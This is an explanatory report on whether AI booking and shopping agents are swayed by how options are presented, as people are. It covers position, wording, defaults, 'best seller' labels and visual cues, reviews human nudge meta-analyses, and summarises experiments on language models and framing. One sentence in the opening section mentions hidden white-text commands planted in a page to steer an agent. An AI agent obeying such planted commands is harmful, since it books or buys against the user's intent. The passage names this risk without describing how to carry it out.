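# Do AI agents inherit or amplify human susceptibility to presentation effects?

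## What are presentation effects, and how do AI agents meet them?

A presentation effect is a change in what someone chooses when only the display or description of the options changes. People show such effects when they vote, shop and book travel. Since 2025, experimenters have been looking for them in AI agents too. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model operate a browser or an account. The user gives an instruction, and the agent looks at a page, picks an action, carries it out and looks again. Some of this is already in commercial use. In *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, Byers (2026) announced hotel booking in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine. A traveller describes a trip, AI Mode returns a list of hotels with reviews and points of comparison, and the traveller can book one without leaving the conversation.

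### One page, two hotels

Suppose a booking page offers two hotels for the same night, the Harbour and the Station. Both cost $180, have the same guest rating, and are a ten-minute walk from where the traveller needs to be. The site then moves the Station from second place to first, replaces a phone snapshot of its room with a professional photograph of the same room, rewords its cancellation rule from "cancel by 2 June and lose $20" to "cancel by 2 June and get $160 back", and adds a "best seller" label beside its name. The room, the price and the rule are unchanged, so if more bookings now go to the Station, the new presentation caused the increase. Experiments usually change one thing at a time, because with four changes at once nobody can tell which one mattered.

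The usual names for these effects overlap a little. A position effect is a change in choice caused by an option's place in a list or on a page. A framing effect is a change caused by wording. The two versions of the cancellation rule are a low-stakes example; in the textbook case, the same medical outcome is described as lives saved or as lives lost. The "best seller" label is social proof, a message that other people bought, rated or approved an option. If the page also has a pre-ticked box for a $15 breakfast, breakfast is the default, the option that takes effect if the chooser changes nothing. Labels and defaults are both nudges, design choices that steer people without removing options or changing costs much.

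Deceptive design, also called a dark pattern, is an interface built to get users to do things they did not intend. The ticked breakfast box would qualify if the site printed it in pale grey underneath the payment button. Hidden commands in a page, such as "book the Station" in white text, are a different problem because they contain instructions for the agent rather than just affecting how the options are presented.

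Two research groups have built pages similar to this one, one varying the page's appearance and the other its text. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, saved real listing pages, including San Francisco hotels on Booking and hotels near Yellowstone on Expedia. They then rewrote only the style code of one listing, changing its colour, size, typeface, sharpness or position but not its text. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, inserted a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" under a product's title in a simulated shop. Their agents received no images. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested worked from images of the page, so they could also have read such a sentence, but an agent that receives no images cannot see a new background colour.

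### How a page reaches the agent

While a person looks at the finished page, an agent gets whatever its designers pass to the model. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sort web agents by what the model receives.

Some agents, called multimodal agents, read screenshots and act by clicking, typing and scrolling. They need a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Examples include OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and phones, also uses screenshots as its main protocol because every platform can supply them. Screenshots preserve colour, size and photographs, but the agent must scroll to see anything below the edge of the screen. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested saw a window of 1280 by 1200 pixels and moved it 600 pixels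 at a time.

Other agents, such as those built with the open-source framework Browser Use, read the page's HTML, the source code from which a browser draws it. The HTML preserves the words well, but it may also include material that is off-screen, hidden or made less noticeable for human readers. Designers can limit what the agent sees, as Cherep and colleagues did by pruning the HTML to only the elements inside the visible window.

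Raw HTML is also long. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) discusses a single form field that takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in an accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page that the browser or operating system generates for assistive technology such as screen readers. The tree lists each button, link, heading and image with its role and label. In *Region4Web* (2026), a study of how much of a page agents need to see, each element becomes one line of text with an identifier, a role, a name and a value. An agent reading this format doesn't see the daylight or the plumped pillows in the Station's new photograph. It gets the image's label if the site supplied one, and otherwise the address of the image file. Many sites label their elements incompletely, so designers often combine the tree with screenshots, and *Building Browser Agents* does not recommend using the tree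 alone.

In the last route, a shop bypasses the web page and sends the agent structured data, a record with named fields such as title, price and stock. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated shops that offered the same products both as web pages and through two such interfaces. They ran agents on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed products and wrong ones, the agents averaged 0.67 on the web pages and 0.75 and 0.76 through the interfaces. They used about 140,000 and 71,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task through the interfaces, compared with 241,000 on the web pages. Developers therefore have good reasons, unrelated to presentation effects, to prefer structured data.

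Structured data removes a good part of the problem, but not all of it. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* documentation, a guide for merchants selling through ChatGPT, has fields for title, description, images, current price and the price before any discount, but none for the colour or size of the listing itself. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* asks for descriptions in plain text. But merchants still choose the wording, and the first image in a record counts as the primary one. Structured data can also contain defaults. In a sample checkout in the documentation, the cheaper of two delivery options is already selected. Social proof can be included too. According to *Performance and compliance*, a guide from commercetools, which makes software for online shops, merchants may add a popularity score calculated from sales or average ratings.

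For the hotel page, the result looks roughly like this:

| Cue | Screenshot | HTML | Accessibility tree | Structured data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the hotels | Yes, as far as the agent scrolls | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the order of the records |
| Background colour | Yes | Only as style code, if designers leave it in | No | No |
| Photograph | Yes | As a file address and any caption | As a label or file address | As a file address |
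| Wording of the cancellation rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a text field holds it |
| "Best seller" label | Yes | Yes, if it is text | Yes, if it is text | As words or a popularity score |
| Ticked breakfast box | Yes | Yes | Yes | As an option already selected |

Order and wording get through everywhere. Colour needs eyes, or something like them.

How an agent reads a page can affect whether it completes a task, as well as what it chooses. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, from the early web to the present, while keeping the tasks and content fixed. Among the open-source agents tested, those that worked from screenshots were more vulnerable to a change of design. This result concerns task completion and doesn't show that the designs swayed the agents' choices, since an agent can also fail because it cannot find the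 search box.

Designers also choose the model's reasoning setting, which determines how much step-by-step text it may produce before it answers. Cherep and colleagues had their agents write out their thinking and keep short notes before every action. Changing the setting can change what a model does with the same page, so a result at one setting may not hold at another.

### What a cue is worth

Not every response to a page is a fault. Some cues carry no information about the option. If a site shuffles its hotels at random, first place means nothing, and a yellow background means nothing about the beds. (If the site sorts by guest rating, first place does mean something, so "order" belongs here only when the order is arbitrary.)

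Other cues may carry some information. A truthful "best seller" label is evidence that other travellers chose the hotel. A default may reflect what suits most customers, or what earns the site the most money. A polished photograph shows the room more clearly, and may also indicate that the hotel could pay for a photographer. How much weight an agent should give these cues depends on the user's goal and how trustworthy the site is.

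Price, refund terms and whether breakfast is included are features of the option itself, so a useful agent has to take them into account.

Presentation is irrelevant when it gives the chooser no information that bears on the user's goal. Colour and random order are clear examples. Published lists of nudges often also include relevant information. The sentences that Cherep and colleagues inserted include "This product is a best seller!", which may be informative, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which changes what the buyer gets for the money, and a notice that the product cannot be returned, which changes the terms of sale. Testing these together is a reasonable way to measure what agents respond to, but only some of the resulting shifts in choice are presentation effects in the strict sense, since a careful human shopper would also want to know about the returns policy.

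### Notation

The idea of including presentation in the choice problem comes from economics. In *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe a choice problem as a pair, where A is the set of available options, or menu, and f is the frame, meaning observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, call frames "payoff-irrelevant inputs". Salant and Rubinstein use "framing effect" for any dependence on f, including the effects of list order and defaults, but here the term refers only to the effects of wording. They also warn that the additional information in a real situation may be relevant to a rational assessment, in which case it is not a frame. This may be true of the "best seller" label.

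Two of their examples fit the hotel page. In one, the chooser values each option x at u(x) and adds a bonus β(x) to whichever option is the default. The chooser keeps the default if u(x) + β(x) is at least as large as the value of every alternative, so a positive bonus biases the choice towards the default. In the other, the chooser goes down a list and takes the first option whose value meets some threshold. If both hotels meet it, the chooser always books the top one, even though being on top adds nothing to its value. If the order of the list varies, someone who saw only the bookings would see both hotels booked and could mistake this chooser for one who is indifferent between them. An experimenter therefore has to control f to tell the difference.

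Salant and Rubinstein's chooser picks one definite option for each pair (A, f). Language models are less tidy, and the same model can give different answers to exactly the same input. The frequency with which that happens is the noise floor. It is therefore better to work with probabilities. Write P(a | A, f) for the probability that a chooser picks option a from menu A under presentation f. The presentation effect on a of changing f′ to f is

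P(a | A, f) − P(a | A, f′).

Suppose an agent books the Station in 60 of 100 runs when it comes first and in 45 of 100 when it comes second. The effect is 15 percentage points. If the agent always books one of the two, the Harbour's booking rate falls by the same 15 points when the Station comes first.

Invariance means that this difference is zero, or smaller than some margin ε, for every option and every irrelevant change of presentation:

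|P(a | A, f) − P(a | A, f′)| ≤ ε.

The equivalence margin ε is the largest shift that a tester treats as negligible. A chooser can be invariant to colour but not to order, so a small shift from one presentation change is very weak evidence about the effects of others.

An agent is also invariant if f and f′ produce the same input to the model, since the effect is then zero by construction. An agent that reads only the accessibility tree, for example, will never respond to a yellow background, because the background colour isn't in its input. This protects the agent from the effect, which may be all that matters to a user, but it doesn't show how the underlying model would weigh colour if it were given screenshots.

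### Share, inherit, amplify

Three claims about agents and people tend to run together, and they need different evidence.

Agents share a human presentation effect when the same cue shifts their choices in the same direction as people's. For example, they share the effect of the "best seller" label if it makes both travellers and agents more likely to choose the Station. If the label makes agents less likely to choose it, they still respond to presentation, but differently from people.

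Agents amplify a presentation effect when they give a cue more weight than people do in the same choices. Showing this requires a matched human baseline, meaning results from people who faced the same options and cues. Even then, a larger percentage-point shift in agents' choices does not necessarily mean they gave the cue more weight.

Agents inherit a presentation effect when it comes from human-written training text or human feedback. Similar choices by agents and people are not enough to show inheritance. A model might favour the first hotel in a list because of how it processes long inputs, not because it learned the habit from people.

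Cherep and colleagues make all three claims in their paper. They warn in the abstract that agents "may inherit and amplify human biases". In the discussion, they say more carefully that agents are swayed in the same directions as people, often much more strongly. The study tested 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had 30 people choose between the same pairs of products, so it provides evidence on whether agents share and amplify human biases. Cherep and colleagues suspect that these biases come from training data and reward signals. They may well be right, but the experiment didn't test this, because it compared finished models without varying their training. Inheritance could also occur without amplification. For example, a model could acquire a preference for best sellers from millions of human reviews and still give the label less weight than people do.

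## How far do wording, defaults and visual cues move people?

The best-known demonstration that wording can change a choice is a question about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A separate group read about the same disease, but with the outcomes described as deaths instead of lives saved. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

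| Wording | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (A or B) | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (C or D) | 22% | 78% |

Programmes A and C are identical, as are B and D, and all four save 200 lives on average. Yet support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower when outcomes were described as deaths rather than lives saved.

Most framing effects are smaller than that. Kühberger (1998), in *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 papers and found a small to moderate overall effect that varied widely between experimental designs. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the disease problem to 36 new samples totalling more than 6,000 people. The effect was about half its original size, with a Cohen's d of 0.60 compared with 1.13 in the original study.

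Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If half of people choose one of two options without a cue, a d of 0.43 means that roughly 67% choose it with the cue, and a d of 0.04 means roughly 52%.

### Three kinds of framing

The disease problem is only one way to reword a choice. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, distinguished three types of framing. In risky-choice framing, people choose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes of both described as gains or as losses. In attribute framing, people rate a single item that has one feature worded in different ways, such as beef described as 80% lean or 20% fat. In goal framing, a message encourages people to do something, such as go for a medical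 check-up, by stressing either what they gain by doing it or what they lose by not doing it.

Attribute framing has a weaker effect than risky-choice or goal framing. *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) pooled 51 studies with nearly 13,500 participants and found a d of 0.26 for attribute framing and 0.44 for each of the other two. The reworded cancellation rule on the hotel page is closest to attribute framing, because the traveller isn't choosing between a sure thing and a gamble, so the 50-point shift in the disease problem would be a poor estimate of how many travellers the rewording sways.

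Even within risky choice, the effect depends on details of the text. The description of Program A gives the 200 people saved and leaves out the other 400, while the description of Program C gives only the 400 who die. The two versions differ in what they omit as well as in tone, and a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 variants of such problems on samples of 906 and 521 people and found that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options are described with only positive information, only negative information, or both. A study that gives an agent "the disease problem" therefore needs to report which version it used.

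According to query theory, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what is good and what is bad about an option, and the earlier questions bring more reasons to mind. Framing affects judgement partly by changing which question comes first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that when experimenters changed the order of the questions, the framing effect fell from a d of 0.92 to 0.39. That is a large drop, but it leaves a fair amount of the effect unexplained.

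### Defaults and the average nudge

Research on nudges covers many more techniques than wording, and its average effects are much more disputed. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies with about two million participants. The average effect was d = 0.43 (0.45 before a correction to the paper). Nudges that change the structure of a choice had larger effects than those that add or reword information or those that help people stick to a plan. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques compared, at d = 0.62.

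Organ donation is a striking example of how much a default can matter. European countries that register people as donors unless they object have registration rates nearly 60 percentage points higher than countries that ask people to sign up. But this is a comparison between countries, not an experiment, and people who never open the form count as registered without making a choice. A social comparison had a much smaller effect. When more than 600,000 American households received letters comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours, they used about 2% less energy.

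Some of these nudges change the option itself and not just its presentation. The largest effect in the data, a d of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains that this number is also a statistical artifact. Customers who finished their main course all got the same maximum score, so the standard deviation was tiny, and dividing by it produced a huge d. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

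The main dispute is about publication bias. If researchers publish successful nudges and leave out the failures, the published average will be too high. One sign of this bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to look convincing. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern and treated the bias as moderate, which would lower the average to 0.31.

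Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought publication bias was severe. They fitted many statistical models of that bias and gave more weight to those that predicted the data better. This lowered the average effect to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14.

The title of the paper by Maier and colleagues is easy to misread, because their analysis leaves open whether nudges have an average effect. The data were almost exactly as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, and the data were about three times as likely if there was a real effect as if there was none. They found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or help people follow through. For structural nudges, the group that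 includes defaults, the evidence was inconclusive, with an estimate of 0.12 and an interval from 0 to 0.43.

Three other teams have estimated how much of the effect remains after correction. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three further methods to the same data. Hu and colleagues pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses of nudging, and Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Emotion Beyond Bias*. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, covered a still wider range of interventions, including financial incentives.

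| Analysis | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.04, or 0.11 with the most precise estimates |
| Szaszi and colleagues | 0.43 | −0.01, 0.07 or 0.08, depending on the method |
| Hu and colleagues, from Conti and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.004, depending on the method |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The data in the third row support an average of either 0.29 or practically zero, depending on the choice of correction.

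Replication Index objects to the near-zero averages on other grounds. The models behind them assume that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, almost as many nudges must backfire as succeed. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so the models imply that many backfiring nudges went unpublished. That may be true, but it is also possible that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The published data alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Under the bell-curve assumption, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26 in the model that Maier and colleagues used, and 0.44 in a model similar to one of those that Szaszi and colleagues used.

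This is a good argument that an average effect of zero doesn't mean nudges never work, and neither Maier and colleagues nor Szaszi and colleagues rule out that some do. The argument is less helpful for predicting the effect of a new nudge, because nobody knows beforehand whether it will be one that works.

In this dispute, the evidence for defaults has held up better than the evidence for other nudges. Szaszi and colleagues, though sceptical of nudges in general, make an exception for defaults, and *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) puts their effect at 0.58, close to the figure from Mertens and colleagues. Messages about what other people do seem weaker, at least in health. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) found a small effect on health behaviour that disappeared after correction for publication bias.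 It is hard to say whether this applies to a "best seller" label, because getting someone to exercise is much harder than getting them to click on one hotel rather than another.

### Why government trials find smaller effects

A complete set of trials gives a better estimate than statistical corrections for missing studies, which are partly guesswork. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for American federal agencies and local governments. The units' 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised take-up (the share of people who did what the letter or email encouraged) by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in comparable trials from academic journals.

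Differences in trial size explain much of the gap. In the working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the median nudge was tested on 484 people in the academic trials and on 10,006 in the government ones. A trial with 484 people can reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. If a letter really raises take-up by 1.4 points, the measured effect in a trial that small must be roughly 4.4 points, three times the true effect, to be statistically significant. If researchers publish only the significant results, every published estimate of that letter's effect from such trials will be far too high, even if each trial was run correctly.

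The academic papers show signs of selective publication. More than four times as many had a best result just above the threshold for significance as just below it, while the government trials showed no jump at the threshold. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that an academic trial without a significant result had only a one-in-ten chance of publication. Correcting for this reduced the average effect in the academic trials from 8.7 points to 3.2, though with a standard error of 1.9.

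The working paper concluded that selective publication and small samples could account for the whole gap. The published version puts their share at about 70%. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves. Academics more often met people in person or redesigned the choice, while government teams mostly sent letters and emails and worked under tighter institutional constraints. Having academics involved made no difference by itself, since government trials with university researchers on the team had effects of about 1 point.

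The academic average also depends heavily on one study. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) showed in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, that including a study of labels on bananas raises the average from 6.4 to 8.7 points.

However, 1.4 points is not a good estimate of how much a booking page moves people. DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their main analysis because the government units had hardly tested any. A letter about a retirement plan competes with everything else in the recipient's day, whereas a traveller on a booking site has already decided to book something. The effect of a nudge also depends on who receives it. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), an analysis based on 123 randomised trials, examines how motivated people already were and whether the nudged action merely replaces something else they would have done.

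### Looking and liking

A visual cue can change a person's attention (which options they look at and for how long) or their judgement (what they think of an option after looking at it). The difference matters for agents because some of them receive the whole page as text, so they don't miss options by failing to look at them.

Laboratory experiments show that attention alone can shift choices. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review of research on attention and buying, describes experiments in which people chose between foods or works of art shown on a screen. The experimenters varied how long each item appeared but changed nothing about the items. People were 6 to 11% more likely to choose an item if they saw it for 900 milliseconds rather than 300.

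Brightness can have a similar effect. In *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (2012), Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues had people choose very quickly between real snacks, some of which stood out more on the screen. When decisions were fast enough, visual prominence influenced choices more than people's own preferences. The bias grew when people did a second mental task at the same time, and it was strongest when they had no clear favourite. Milosavljevic and colleagues attribute the bias to the brighter packet drawing attention first. *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* (2020) reports that prominence matters over and above how healthy or tasty people find the food.

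People make these choices at a glance, but someone booking a hotel usually takes longer. More generally, for nudges that highlight an option, the 2023 meta-analysis of nudge and sludge found an average d of 0.27. It found 0.81 for changes in an option's appearance, but that figure is too uncertain to use because it comes from only two estimates and has a very wide interval.

The best evidence on ranking comes from an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some users hotels in random order. Random order matters because booking sites normally put the hotels that people are likely to want at the top, and those hotels would get more bookings anywhere on the page. Using data from the experiment, Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, found that hotels nearer the top got more clicks, but that once people had clicked on a hotel, its position had no effect on whether they booked it.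 Ranking therefore affected which hotels people looked at but not how they judged them. These travellers behaved rather like the chooser in Salant and Rubinstein's model who works down a list and may never reach the bottom. Ursu valued one position on the list at $1.92 on average, less than earlier studies had estimated without random rankings.

The effect of photographs is harder to interpret. *What Makes a Good Image?* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,423 Airbnb properties for 16 months. Some hosts had their own snapshots replaced with pictures by Airbnb's photographers. The study compared changes over time across properties and found occupancy 8.98% higher with the professional pictures. But hosts were not randomly assigned a photographer, and those who arranged a professional shoot may have improved their listings in other ways at the same time. We also can't tell from occupancy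 whether the pictures attracted more clicks, made the rooms seem nicer or gave guests a clearer view of what they were paying for. Only the first two would count as presentation effects.

### Choosing a human yardstick for agents

An agent can look very suggestible or almost immune, depending on the comparison. A cue that shifts its choices by 15 percentage points would have ten times the average effect of a government letter, but less than a third of the original effect in the disease problem. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) stress in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that the same nudge can be highly effective in some conditions and ineffective in others, so neither comparison can replace a matched human baseline.

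Comparisons between agents and people should also use similar settings. Most tests of agents resemble laboratory experiments, with a handful of options, a visible cue and a forced choice. Effects on people are smaller in the field partly because they can ignore a letter or close a page. An agent whose only task is to choose can't do that, so a larger effect than in field studies doesn't by itself show that the agent is more biased than people.

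Experimenters can also show an agent both wordings of the same problem, which is awkward to do with people. Most framing studies show each person only one wording, because someone who has just read about lives saved may recognise the same problem in terms of lives lost. To show 102 people both versions of all three kinds of framing, Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) held two sessions a week apart. A model that starts afresh each time can answer both versions within a minute, and can repeat this hundreds of times. This makes small effects much easier to detect in agents than in people, so an effect that is statistically significant in agents but not in people is not necessarily larger in agents.

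Selective reporting could also inflate the published effects on agents, as it inflated the 8.7-point figure in the nudge literature. Researchers can easily try another cue, prompt or model, and they may report mainly the combinations that produced a shift.

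## Do language models respond to gain and loss wording as people do?

When a language model chooses without reasoning first, gain and loss wording usually shifts its choices in the same direction as people's. It takes the safe option when the text mentions what that option saves, and gambles more often when the text mentions what that option loses. Reasoning seems to make models less sensitive to the wording, but how much less depends on the options and the answers they are allowed to give.

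### The disease problem, given to models

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) matches the classic human experiments most closely. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four problems with the same structure as the disease problem. The problems involve 600 people in an outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 units of municipal equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares in a wildfire. The safe option keeps a third for certain. The risky option keeps either everything or nothing, with a 1-in-3 chance of keeping everything in two problems and a chance of 10% to 50% in the other two.

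Each problem also had a mirrored version that gave the same facts in the opposite wording. Without the mirrored versions, a difference in how models respond to an outbreak described in lives saved and a wildfire described in land lost could come from the topic rather than the wording.

Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models, all without reasoning. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option when it had nothing else to read, then the percentage-point gap between gain and loss wording. The last three columns give the gap when the model could read extra information cards about the options.

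| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

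Without cards, four of the six gaps are larger than the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, but the size of a gap also depends on the exact phrasing. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the four original problems twice, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording, the no-card gap varied by 7 to 50 points between versions, depending on the model. A model with a gap of 60 points on one text might therefore have a much smaller gap on another text with the same meaning.

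### Does more information help?

A shopping agent can usually read more than two sentences about each option, and the cards roughly imitated this. Each problem had seven cards, on topics such as cost, timing, side effects and the worst case, and each card had a line about both options. The model saw the names of the cards, selected a maximum of two, three or four to read, and then chose an option.

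Every model had a smaller gap with two cards than with none. The gaps for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o kept shrinking with more cards, but GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none. Only two of the 18 gaps with cards were clearly below 10 points, the threshold Chandramouli and Gernand chose.

Better information may explain only part of the improvement. Most of the added details count against the gamble, which takes effect later, has more side effects and does more damage if it fails. A model that gambles under loss wording therefore has new reasons to choose the safe option, and the gap can shrink even if the model is just as sensitive to wording as before. The cards also describe outcomes both as kept and as lost, so a model may read both wordings before it chooses. The prompt format also changed between no cards and two cards, which could account for some of the drop.

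For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from one sentence, "400 people will die for certain". With cards, the two models chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs of the problem containing that sentence, compared with at least 96.7% in every other problem. The disease problem may have been in the models' training text, or the mention of deaths may itself matter. Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test either explanation. The two versions of the outbreak problem also leave out different facts, as do the two versions of the original disease problem.

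*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a similar result for Jev, a decision model that returns a choice and a probability for each option. Loss wording raised the probability that Jev gave to the risky option by about 34 percentage points in the original version of a framing problem, but lowered it by about 11 in an edited version. Only the increase matches the human effect, so whether Jev appears to share that effect depends on which version is tested.

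Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original problems to 198 students. When students opened no cards or only one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a difference of 19 points before rounding (95% interval 8 to 30). When they opened more cards, their choices showed no clear difference between the two wordings, although the estimates were imprecise.

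The study's design weakens this evidence about people. The students never saw the mirrored versions, so the gain problems were always the outbreak and the fund, and the loss problems were always the storm and the wildfire. The gain problems also always came first. Students chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer in the later problems, perhaps because they were tired or bored. The direction of the students' result fits the idea that models share the human effect, but their 19-point gap isn't a matched baseline for the models' gaps of 27 to 79 points, and Chandramouli and Gernand don't compare the sizes.

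### Reasoning models and gambles

Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, because an earlier study had found them largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. That study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. One pair set an 80% chance of 5,000 against a certain 3,500, and another set a 33% chance of 100 against a 34% chance of 96. Each pair was presented as gains and as losses, in both orders. The text either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from them.

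The models fell into a reasoning group, which included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a conversational group, which included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. But the conversational models didn't closely match people either, and the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with human choices.

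The order of the two gambles strongly influenced the conversational models but made almost no difference to the reasoning models. People's sensitivity to order was closer to that of the reasoning models. Replacing stated odds with a list of past payoffs also changed the conversational models' choices far more than the reasoning models'. This contrast is still informative, although a list of payoffs changes more than the presentation, since 20 draws from an 80% gamble might contain 14 wins or 18.

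For gain and loss wording, Ge and colleagues defined a measure called frame consistency:

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share of times a chooser picks a given gamble from a pair. The reasoning models again did well, and the conversational models did worse than people. Taken at face value, this means that conversational models amplify the framing effect and reasoning models have lost it.

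However, the formula measures something other than the effect in the disease problem. There, the two wordings describe the same outcomes, so an invariant chooser picks each option equally often under both. In the gambles, the loss version turns winning 5,000 into losing 5,000, which is a different outcome. Someone who goes by average payoffs should take the 80% gamble when it is a gain (4,000 on average against 3,500) and avoid it when it is a loss. The formula therefore gives its top score to choosers whose two percentages add up to 100, and some surprising characters qualify:

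| Chooser | Takes the gamble with gains | Takes the gamble with losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Plays safe with gains, gambles with losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always plays safe | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The second row is the typical human pattern from the disease problem, and it scores as perfectly consistent. The third is a person who steadily dislikes risk, and it gets the lowest possible score. So people's good result doesn't show that gain and loss wording has no effect on them. Some of that result may even come from near-random choice, because in the behavioural model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the human data, people choose almost at random between stated losses.

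The study shows that reasoning models follow average payoffs for both gains and losses, and that they ignore order. We can't infer from it how they would handle the disease problem, where the options have equal averages.

Wang and Zhang (2026) give a better indication of that in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They had 82 models vote for option A or B. Anyone who votes A survives, and anyone who votes B dies unless enough others vote B too. One version of the prompt opens by promising survival to those who choose A. The other describes what happens if a majority chooses A or B, including that everyone survives if the majority chooses B. The models voted B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

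| | First version, votes for B | Second version, votes for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 5.4% | 81.1% | 75.7 points |
| Thinking on | 0.3% | 25.4% | 25.1 points |

The right vote depends on how everyone else votes, so it can't be calculated from the text alone. Models that reasoned showed a much smaller effect, but their votes still shifted by 25 points. Wang and Zhang describe this comparison as exploratory, and the difference may partly reflect which models had thinking turned on. The two texts are also logically equivalent but not equally explicit, because the second leaves the reader to work out that A voters are safe. The study had no human participants.

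### Advice with no sum to do

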